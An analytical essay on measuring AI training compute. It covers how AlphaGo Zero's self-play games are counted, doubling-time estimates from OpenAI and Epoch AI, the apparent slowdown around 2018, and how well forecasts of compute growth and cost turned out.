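Within a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the average value of the positions found after that move so far. The second is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the bonus equals P/(1 + N), a move with P = 0.6 and five tries gets a bonus of 0.1, and an untried move with P = 0.2 gets 0.2. The search tries the untried move next unless the other move's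 average value is more than 0.1 higher.

Thousands of machines can play at once because no game depends on another. A game of 200 moves takes 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds per move. The search probabilities for all its positions take up about 0.3 MB, so a machine sends only about 4 KB per second, plus a little for the positions. It also occasionally downloads new weights. If they arrive late, the machine plays some games with a slightly older network, but the results of those games are still valid, so the delay does much less harm than stale gradients do in asynchronous training.

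### What the games cost

Silver and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The larger one has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each and trained for 40 days. Each layer applies 256 filters of size 3 × 3 × 256 at each of the board's 361 points, which takes 0.43 billion FLOP. The 80 layers take about 34 billion FLOP per forward pass.

The run made 3.1 million updates with 2,048 positions each, and 29 million games supplied those positions. If a game has about 200 moves and each simulation requires one forward pass, the two parts of training cost:

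updates: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 34 billion × 3 ≈ **6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP**

games: 29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 34 billion ≈ **3.2 × 10²³ FLOP**

Producing a position took 1,600 forward passes, while training on one took the equivalent of three forward passes. The program generated about 5.8 billion positions and trained on 6.3 billion, so it used each position about once on average. Playing therefore took almost 500 times as much compute as updating the network.

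The calculation assumes an average game length, but the exact value matters little here. An average of 250 moves would raise the second figure to about 4 × 10²³. The calculation also assumes that the 40-day run used 1,600 simulations per move, the number Silver and colleagues give for their shorter run.

That run lasted three days and used a network with 20 blocks. The same method gives about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP for its 4.9 million games, a twelfth of the figure for the larger run's games. The three-day version won all 100 games it played against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

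The time per move gives a rough check by the second method. With the smaller network, 1,600 forward passes take 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so a machine that does them in 0.4 seconds runs at about 68 trillion operations per second. Google's first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion, so one chip could just about reach this speed and four could reach it easily. *AlphaGo Zero*, a blog analysis of the paper, calculates from the number and length of the games that about 2,000 TPUs played in parallel, and reports that Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed this. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes four TPUs per machine and arrives at 6,380. The two estimates use different numbers of chips per game, but the total amount of computation is the same in both.

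### Two figures for one run

These calculations explain why the published figures for AlphaGo Zero differ so much. OpenAI estimated its training compute at about 300,000 times AlexNet's, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The updates alone used only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute, so OpenAI must have counted the games. Epoch AI listed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a long time. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still named AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models above 10²³ FLOP.

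Epoch AI's current figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰ closely matches the compute used for the updates alone. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not list the revision, and its estimation guide has no rule for self-play. The guide's standard formula multiplies the compute for three forward passes by the number of training examples. Applied to AlphaGo Zero, it leaves out the compute used to produce those examples through self-play. The match is close enough that this omission is almost certainly the reason for the revision.

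The entry for AlphaZero supports the same conclusion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes this successor, which also learned chess and shogi by self-play. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for it but only 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to *The role of trust in human-machine teaming and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), 5,000 of the chips were first-generation TPUs and the other 64 were second-generation TPUs that trained the network. First-generation TPUs can only run trained networks, so these 5,000 played the games. At peak speed, they could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations in four minutes. Epoch AI therefore counts the chips that played the games but leaves their operations out of the compute figure.

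### Whether the games should count

The simplest argument for counting the compute used for self-play games is that AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without them. Repeating the run would require the computers that played the games as well as those that updated the network. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* puts the price of replicating the AlphaGo Zero paper's experiments at about $35 million, almost all of it for self-play rather than for the 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs that updated the network.

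Much of the network's improvement also came from the search. After 40 days of training, the network's rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games out of four. The program used compute for search during training so that the network could learn from much better moves than it would have chosen without search. A search that used less compute would have given it worse examples.

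One argument against counting self-play is that training compute totals for other networks exclude the effort of producing their data. AlexNet's total leaves out the work of taking and labelling 1.2 million photographs. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games between human players, and the usual method would count only the updates in its training compute. If self-play counts, two networks of the same design could have totals that differ by a factor of hundreds after the same number of updates, solely because one of them learned from self-play instead of human games.

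Data from self-play can also train more than one network. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games to compare their designs. Adding all the compute used to generate the games to each network's total would count the same operations four times, while leaving it out would understate the compute behind all four.

The larger figure is the better measure of how much compute a run used. Unlike a collection of photographs that existed beforehand, the games were part of the training process, and each improvement to the network changed the next games. The smaller figure is more useful for comparing how much different kinds of networks learned from their examples, but it needs a label such as "update compute". Without one, Epoch AI's list gives the odd impression that AlphaGo Lee, the program that played Lee Sedol, took three times as much compute to train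 as the far stronger AlphaGo Zero.

Counting AlphaGo Zero's self-play games or leaving them out also affects comparisons with later models. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. That is almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's total with the games and about 480 times its total without them. Growth rates fitted to these runs also depend on how the fit treats the Go programs.

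Whether to count the compute used to choose actions matters little for most other game-playing systems. DQN, a 2013 program for Atari games, needed only one forward pass to choose an action, and each update used 32 examples, so OpenAI left out very little by counting only the updates. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, also chose their actions without a tree search. Epoch AI still lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and OpenAI Five at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

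### Language models that learn from their own answers

According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, a reinforcement learning system for language models has three parts. A generator produces answers to a set of prompts, an environment scores them, for example by running the code in an answer, and a trainer updates the model. SemiAnalysis says that much of the computing goes into generating text because the model usually makes several attempts at each question.

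Training a language model on its own answers divides the operations between generation and updates much more evenly than AlphaGo Zero did. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If training uses each answer once, generation adds only about a third to the compute used for updates. Generating answers that are then discarded adds more.

Measuring chip time gives a very different result. Gage (2025), writing for the investment firm Amplify Partners, reports that in many top laboratories up to 90% of the GPUs in a reinforcement learning run generate data. The model produces its answers one token at a time, and the chip must reread the weights from memory for each token. Even with many answers in a batch, a GPU often spends more time on memory access than on arithmetic.

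Counting operations and estimating from chip time gave results 7% apart for AlexNet, but they can therefore differ by a large factor for reinforcement learning. If 90% of the GPUs generate outputs and 10% train the model, counting operations gives about 1.3 times the compute of the updates, while an estimate from chip time that assumes the same utilization everywhere gives 10 times. So Epoch AI assumes lower utilization for reinforcement learning (5% to 20%) than for the earlier training on text (15% to 35%).

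Databases may also record post-training compute separately. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of Epoch AI's database, has one field for training compute and another for post-training compute, which covers reinforcement learning and other adjustments after the main run. Someone who reads only the first field could miss a growing part of the compute a developer used for a model.

Epoch AI describes a similar gap in distillation, where a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The total compute includes training the teacher, generating its outputs and training the student. Policies based on training compute typically count only the student's training.

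## How fast training compute grew

Estimates of the doubling time for training compute since about 2010 range from 3.4 to 10 months. Analysts nearly always plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Their estimates differ mostly because they include different models and choose different start and end dates.

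| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 large, well-known results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 10 older results | 1959–2012 | about 24 | 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone models | 1952–2010 | 21 | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 | 4.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | Sept. 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 2.3× |
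| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | about 2018–May 2024 | 5.8 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI, current | 428 notable models | since 2010 | 5.6 | 4.4× |

OpenAI chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the first published version of OpenAI's analysis, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 under the chart. OpenAI later changed this to 3.4. It also changed the doubling time it used for Moore's law from 18 months to two years, which reduced the growth it expected from Moore's law alone over the same period from 12-fold to 7-fold.

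The 2019 addendum covers models as far back as the perceptron, an early single-layer network. Many of the older papers omit details of their computers, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. For the earlier period, Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 21 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months, which includes OpenAI's estimate of two years. Both groups found that growth sped up sharply around 2010 to 2012. Starting the fit for the later trend in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

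Sevilla and colleagues started with 123 "milestone" systems. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. They saw a separate group of models emerge in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. They first picked out this group by eye and then set a statistical cut-off to match.

Epoch AI has since replaced that group with frontier models, defined as those among the top ten by training compute when they were released. Both definitions are meant to capture the largest runs, and both use the same database, but for 2010 to 2024 the old one gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one 5.3×. Over ten years, projections from those two rates would differ by a factor of 36. The new definition is less arbitrary, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.2× and 5.4×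 a year.

(Epoch AI's current figure for all notable models has a small puzzle of its own. The headline gives 4.4× a year, but the regression table on the same page gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.)

### The same years give nearly the same answer

Sevilla and colleagues largely reconciled the two doubling times, 3.4 and 5.7 months, by restricting their own data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. The 31 models in that period gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. The 95% interval was 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even with twice as many models as OpenAI had, five years of data could not distinguish a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of 5.7.

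Their fit for the following period, up to February 2022, gives a doubling time of 4.5 months. Growth is faster in both periods than in the fit to the whole span, which gives 5.7 months. This can happen only if the two lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentieth of that. The gap appears because several exceptionally large runs near the end of the first period pulled its line up and the second period began with many ordinary ones, not because typical models shrank by a factor of 20 that month.

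Sevilla and colleagues suggest that either a single trend slowed after 2017, or the very large models formed a separate trend, which OpenAI had mixed with the ordinary one. They prefer the second explanation, partly because companies were suddenly willing to spend far more on a few projects, but say they are not confident in the distinction. There are too few very large models to settle the question. Their doubling time was 3.0 months up to AlphaZero, based on 7 models, and 8.7 months afterwards, based on 15.

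### Outliers in a small sample

With 15 points, one or two unusual runs can change the result noticeably. OpenAI published compute figures for 11 of the systems, and a twelfth, for AlphaGo Zero, follows from the 300,000-fold increase it reported over AlexNet. A line fitted to these 12 gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the published one. The table shows how the doubling time changes with the sample.

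| Systems in the fit | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 | 12× |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 | 10× |
| Without AlphaGo Zero and DQN | 4.2 | 7× |
| All 12, with AlphaGo Zero's games left out of its compute | 4.0 | 8× |

AlphaGo Zero raises the end of the trend line, and DQN, the Atari program from 2013, lowers the beginning. DQN used only a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute, so it hardly fits OpenAI's requirement that a result use a lot of compute for its time. Growth was very fast on any of these fits, but extending the line five more years at 12× a year instead of 7× gives a figure about 14 times larger.

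An unusually high value near the start of the data makes growth look slower. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, the training compute of record-breaking models doubled every 8.5 months between 2016 and 2022, or every 7.5 months without AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master. Removing those two programs increases the number of record-breakers from seven to nine, because several later models used more compute than any earlier model except those two. It also makes the remaining points lie much closer to a line.

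A trend fitted to a whole field is less sensitive to single models, but it can hide differences within the field. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for image models. For games, the central estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute, and Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend. Even so, game programs were among the highest points in OpenAI's chart.

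### Choosing the endpoints

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to compare two training runs and ignore those between them. With Epoch AI's current figures, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of runs.

| From | To | Growth | Months | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Sept. 2012 | Google's translation system, Sept. 2016 | 14,000× | 48 | 3.5 |
| AlexNet | Architecture search, Nov. 2016 | 4,700× | 49 | 4.0 |
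| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101, May 2018 | 18,500× | 67 | 4.7 |
| AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero, Oct. 2017, updates only | 1,400× | 61 | 5.8 |
| Google's translation system | GPT-3, May 2020 | 47× | 44 | 7.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | GPT-3 | 36× | 25 | 4.8 |

If AlphaGo Zero's games count, as they did for OpenAI, its row changes to 300,000× and 3.3 months.

The 3.5-month doubling time in the first row matches OpenAI's trend, but it depends on the guessed factor of 32 in the translation system's estimate. A factor of 100 would give 3.1 months, and a factor of 10 would give 4.0. Counting only the published run would give about 5.5 months.

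In the last two rows, whether growth appears to slow depends on where the period is split. If it is split at the translation system, the doubling time rises from 3.5 to 7.9 months, a large slowdown. If it is split at ResNeXt-101, the doubling time barely changes, from 4.7 to 4.8 months. Both splits use the same start, end and estimates.

### The slowdown around 2018

The first reports of a slowdown relied heavily on AlphaGo Zero, and their results depend too much on how its compute is counted to show much about the field. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, extended OpenAI's data with seven later models and found that growth had nearly stalled. By Lyzhov's count, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero did two and a half years earlier, which would mean a doubling time of about four and a half years. If only the compute for AlphaGo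 Zero's updates is counted, GPT-3 used 480 times as much, and the doubling time falls to 3.5 months.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, used more models, taking every one with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. A line with a bend fitted the data far better than a straight one. Lohn compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The bent line scored better by 32, and Lohn's scale treats a difference between 5 and 10 as strong evidence.

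But the selection rule gives the Go programs even more influence. If the record is AlphaGo Zero's, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP as Epoch AI then listed it, a later model needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to be included. In the current list, no run from the start of 2018 until October 2019 reaches that. The rule would therefore exclude ResNeXt-101, BERT and GPT-2, and so miss nearly two years of growth.

Epoch AI's 2024 test is more convincing because it excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. A bent line still scored 21 points better than a straight one, and it scored better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Growth slowed to 4.2× a year (90% interval: 3.6 to 4.9) after a bend in early 2018, though the bend could lie anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. Including the two Go programs lowers the later rate to 3.3× a year. For notable models as a whole, a bent line was no better than a straight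 one, so the slowdown seems to be confined to the largest runs.

It is less clear how much growth slowed. With the Go programs excluded, a fit that allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope gives a rate of 4.8× a year after 2018, not far from the 5.3× for the whole period. Epoch AI warns that the size and date of the slowdown are sensitive to such choices.

A cruder check needs no fitted line. Epoch AI's current figures, which include its data on training clusters back to 1950, give the largest and the tenth-largest run up to any date:

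| Date | Largest run so far (FLOP) | Tenth largest (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1,900 |
| End of 2012 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 38 |
| End of 2017 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 19 |
| End of May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 24 |

From 2013 to 2017, the compute used in the largest training run doubled every 4.9 months, and that of the tenth largest every 4.6 months. From then until May 2020, the doubling times were 5.2 and 5.5 months. Annual growth for the tenth-largest run fell from 6.2× to 4.5×. This agrees with Epoch AI's fit in direction and roughly in size, and it suggests a moderate slowdown rather than the near-stop that Lyzhov described. It also suggests that a doubling time of 3.4 months was somewhat too fast for the frontier as a whole before 2018. A range of 4.5 to 5 months fits better, unless one counts the compute used for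 AlphaGo Zero's games and treats that run as typical.

### Chips, speed and days

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the training time, so its growth can be split into changes in each factor. OpenAI's estimates include these factors for AlexNet and two large runs from late 2016. AlexNet used 2 cards rated at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 5.5 days. Of the two later runs, one was an architecture search that used 800 cards rated at 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 28 days, and the other was the image network Xception, which used 60 cards rated at 8.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 30 days. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for all three, so utilization accounts for none of the estimated growth.

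The table adds Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models since 2018. Figures in brackets are annual rates.

| | Chips | Speed per chip | Training time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to architecture search | 400× (4.3×) | 2.7× (1.3×) | 5.1× (1.5×) | 5,400× (8.1×) |
| AlexNet to Xception | 30× (2.3×) | 5.4× (1.5×) | 5.5× (1.5×) | 880× (5.4×) |
| Frontier models since 2018 | (1.7×) | (1.4×) | (1.5×) | (3.6×) |

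The product in the last row is below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack a figure for at least one of the three factors. For models with all three figures, the trend is 4.3×.

Speed per chip and training time each grew at about the same annual rate before and after 2018, but growth in the number of chips slowed from between 2.3× and 4.3× a year to 1.7×. The slowdown is slightly larger if the two chips on each of Xception's K80 cards are counted separately. Counted that way, Xception used 60 times as many chips as AlexNet, and each was 2.7 times as fast, the same factor as for the architecture search. ResNeXt-101, trained on 336 GPUs, also fits the earlier pattern, with the number of chips growing about 2.5× a year.

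These comparisons use only a few runs, and the architecture search is a favourable case because its GPUs hardly had to communicate. Epoch AI also has little data on utilization, with figures for only 22 of its models. Utilization seems to have improved by about 1.1× a year.

The split also fits the stages that OpenAI describes. Between 2012–2014 and 2014–2016, the upper end of the range rose 100-fold. The largest number of GPUs rose from 8 to 100, and their top speed rose from about 2 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. Together these increases account for a factor of 63, which leaves only a factor of 1.6 for longer runs and better utilization. The architecture search in late 2016 instead reached a large total by using many GPUs. It had 800 K40 cards, which dated from 2013 and were slower than the best ones available.

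Most of the increase came from laboratories putting far more expensive hardware into a single run. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000 at launch prices. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, or 1,000 to 9,000 times as much. At the long-run trend in GPU prices, a dollar would have bought about 4 times as much speed after the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaGo Zero trained for about 7 times as long as AlexNet. Multiplying these factors gives growth of roughly 30,000 to 260,000 times, compared with OpenAI's figure of 300,000. Specialized chips could account for the rest.

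OpenAI noted that companies did not have to buy all of their training chips specifically for training. Most neural network computing in 2018 went into running finished models, so a company could move chips it already owned to a large training run.

### Were the early runs small for their time?

Epoch AI's explanation for the slowdown is that there may have been a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning that researchers' experiments used much less computing power than was available. Once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take time to build. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account, but several of its implications can be checked.

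Large numbers of machines were available. Epoch AI's data include two language models from June 2007, one trained on 400 machines and the other on 1,500. They used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP respectively, or 1.6 and 3 times as much as AlexNet did five years later. The next-largest run in the data from before 2010, a neural language model from 2000, used less than a hundredth as much as either.

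However, the two models of 2007 estimated the probability of a word by counting how often it had followed the preceding words in a large collection of text, without using a neural network. This work is far easier to divide than neural network training because machines can count words in separate documents and add up the totals at the end. The 2007 models are evidence that a company could assemble 1,500 machines for one model, but not that a neural network could have made good use of them.

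Google's 2012 face and cat network ran on 1,000 machines for three days, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at only 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's. At the rough speed estimated earlier for their 16,000 processor cores, those machines could have performed about 10²⁰ operations in that time, so training used less than 1% of their capacity. Both totals are approximate, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter.

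So there was a compute overhang, but much of it was unusable until engineers found ways to train one network on many chips. Faster connections, all-reduce and large batches made this possible between 2013 and 2018. This earlier limit explains the stepwise growth better than a simple decision to spend more would. It also explains why architecture search and self-play, which need little communication between chips, were the first to use hundreds or thousands of them.

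The comparison of the largest and tenth-largest runs gives mixed support for an overhang. The gap between them shrank from 1,900-fold to 38-fold between 2010 and 2012, as neural networks on GPUs caught up with the models of 2007. It changed little after that, so growth from 2013 onwards did not come from ordinary projects catching up with a known leader. If an overhang remained, it was in hardware that no training run had yet used.

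The proposed limit near 10²² FLOP fits the current data surprisingly well. Google's translation system reached 6.6 × 10²¹ in September 2016, and ResNeXt-101 reached 8.7 × 10²¹ in May 2018. No run passed 10²² until September 2019, when NVIDIA trained the language model Megatron-LM with 1.1 × 10²². Within six weeks, the StarCraft program AlphaStar had used ten times as much. We would expect such a pause and jump if laboratories had to build new clusters first. The evidence is weakened by the translation figure, which could be too high by a factor of three, and by AlphaGo Zero, which passed the limit in 2017 if its games count. However, AlphaGo Zero weakens it less than it seems to, since self-play did not need a tightly connected cluster.

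Language models are a second case of the same pattern. GPT-1 appeared a month after ResNeXt-101 and used about a five-hundredth of its training compute, far below what laboratories could already do. From June 2017 to May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year, almost twice as fast as that of frontier models in general. Growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year once they had caught up with the frontier around mid-2020. This supports the mechanism, but not the particular date of 2018.

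Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes for the slower growth of very large models. One is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, though it came too late to explain a bend in 2018. Another, close to Epoch AI's explanation, is the difficulty of building software and hardware for models spread over many chips. A third is cost. One estimate put the cloud computing for Google's 2019 T5 language-model project at $10 million. Companies may also have kept some large models secret, in which case part of the slowdown would only reflect their absence from the data. Lohn points to diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in spending brings a smaller improvement.

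The low cost of early runs and the overhang of unused hardware are hard to separate as explanations for the growth. A laboratory that moves from $1,000 of hardware to $1 million can take the money from an existing budget, and often the chips from an existing data centre. Another thousandfold increase, to $1 billion, would require new investors and new buildings. On either explanation, the growth from 2012 to 2018 depended on starting from very small runs. A forecaster who extended its rate had to assume that spending and clusters would keep growing just as fast after laboratories had used up their existing budgets and data centres.

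## Forecasts of future training compute and how they turned out

OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018, and by July forecasters were working out how long the trend could last. To keep up with the trend, laboratories had to multiply the compute of their largest run by more than ten every year, starting from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. They soon fell far behind, though the compute used in the largest runs has since grown about four- to fivefold a year.

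### OpenAI's case for several more years

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. Startups were designing AI chips intended to perform more operations per watt. Methods of using many chips could also be combined to use even more. For example, an architecture search that trains 100 candidates at a time, each on 100 chips, would use 10,000 chips. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, while the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars.

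OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. It concluded only that nobody should be confident the trend would stop in the short term.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a bolder forecast. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) reports that he told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware technology. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years would have increased compute 200,000-fold. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, the largest known training run when those five years ended in mid-2023, used about 140 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero when the compute for AlphaGo Zero's self-play games is counted.

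The argument from the hardware budget has held up better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that spending on AI chips and data centres alone will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### When the money would run out

Ryan Carey calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Carey assumed that the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

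Carey started from a rough estimate of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. The final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices for TPUs, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that. The table shows how long costs could keep rising from the $10 million estimate, with dates counted from July 2018.

| Who pays | Most they could spend on one run | Years left | Date |
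|---|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 2022 to early 2023 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 2023 to mid-2024 |
| The US government, with specialized chips that cut prices a further 1,000-fold | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 | late 2026 to 2028 |

The company limit is roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The government limit is 1% of US GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

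Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. With this corrected, compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The company limit then comes sooner, after 3.5 to 4.2 years, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

Carey called these dates upper bounds and warned that the trend could end sooner, which it did. Laboratories did not come near the limits by those dates. A company that followed the trend to its limit in 2022 would have trained a model with about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and no known run had used that much by late 2026. Companies reached budgets of the size Carey considered only years later. According to Epoch AI, Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, although that covers research and serving users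 as well as training.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, accepted Carey's reasoning and predicted that the trend would last at most about two and a half more years. It also forecast a training run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 exceeded that amount four years later.

### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same data could make people more pessimistic about AI. Someone who had assumed that the largest runs grew only as fast as Moore's law would have attributed the progress since 2012 to a 7-fold increase in compute, or about three doublings. If the increase was really 300,000-fold, the same progress took 18 doublings, so each doubling achieved about a sixth as much as they had thought. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, because nobody can repeat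 a 300,000-fold increase many times.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading. In drug development, for example, people see it as a problem when research spending grows fast but output stays steady, and Garfinkel wanted a clear reason for treating AI differently. The data also cover only the best-funded projects, so they matter less if progress depends on the compute that a typical good researcher has.

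*On AI and Compute* replied that an observer surprised by the compute figures could instead conclude that AI systems were already more capable than they looked, since capability is hard to measure precisely. That dispute is about how much capability compute produces, but Garfinkel was right that compute could not keep growing at that pace.

### Reports of a slowdown

By 2021, Lyzhov thought the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. Lyzhov estimated that a training run on the trend line would need around 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

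Lyzhov was right that training compute was no longer doubling every 3.4 months. But growth nearly stopped in Lyzhov's data partly because the data counted AlphaGo Zero's games, and the slowdown did not last. Google's language model PaLM (April 2022) used 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 (March 2023) used 68 times as much as GPT-3.

Lohn and Musser (2022), policy researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked how long the trend could continue in principle. In their report, also called *AI and Compute*, they gave three reasons to expect a slowdown: cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating them.

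They priced compute at what Google charged for its TPUs, about $450 per pfs-day at peak speed. A run on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million pfs-days and cost more than $450 million. After that the cost would have doubled every 3.4 months:

| Date | The largest run would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
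| May 2023 | the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP ($450 billion) |
| June 2026 | the entire US GDP |

Cheaper chips would hardly have delayed the last date. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the cost of staying on the trend doubles every 3.7 months instead of every 3.4, and the last date moves only to November 2026. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it moves to May 2027.

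Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend had continued, a single training run finishing in December 2025 would have used all of them for three years. As they acknowledged, the estimate of 35 million was probably much too high, because they assumed that data centres' share of NVIDIA's revenue equalled their share of its chips. But the trend was so steep that a tenfold error in estimating chip supply, or any other limit, would move the date when the trend reaches that limit by only about a year.

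Lohn and Musser's third reason was the traffic between processors, which they called arguably the main obstacle to larger models. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021 with 530 billion parameters, filled 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser also noted that some experts doubted whether Transformers could use many more chips at once.

This was the weakest of the three arguments. According to Epoch AI's data on cluster sizes, Megatron-Turing trained on 4,480 chips, GPT-4 on 25,000, and xAI's 2025 model Grok 3 on 80,000. Engineers kept solving the problem, partly by combining the kinds of parallelism that GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow had introduced.

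Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break before 2026 and that it had probably broken already. They noted that GPT-3 was below the line. (Elsewhere they write that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, which their own figures contradict. An increase of 600,000-fold over AlexNet in 92 months is a doubling every 4.8 months.)

Lohn and Musser were less accurate in expecting later progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers Lohn's 2023 follow-up, similarly describes demand for the largest models as slowing. Algorithms did improve, but laboratories also kept scaling up, and Lohn and Musser's own cost estimates showed that they could afford to. They calculated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need 450,000 pfs-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200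 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about half that much compute.

### Scoring the extrapolation

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have reached about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and about 9 × 10²⁸ by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 2.1 × 10²⁵. The extrapolation was about 270 times too high after two and a half years and 4,000 times too high after five and a half. No known training run passed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025, almost five years later than the extrapolation implied.

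Much of the early error comes from starting the forecast at AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the line that fits OpenAI's systems as a group. A forecast that starts from the line is lower. Lohn and Musser's version of the line reached only 20,000 pfs-days in May 2020. Leaving out the compute used to play AlphaGo Zero's games lowers the forecast further.

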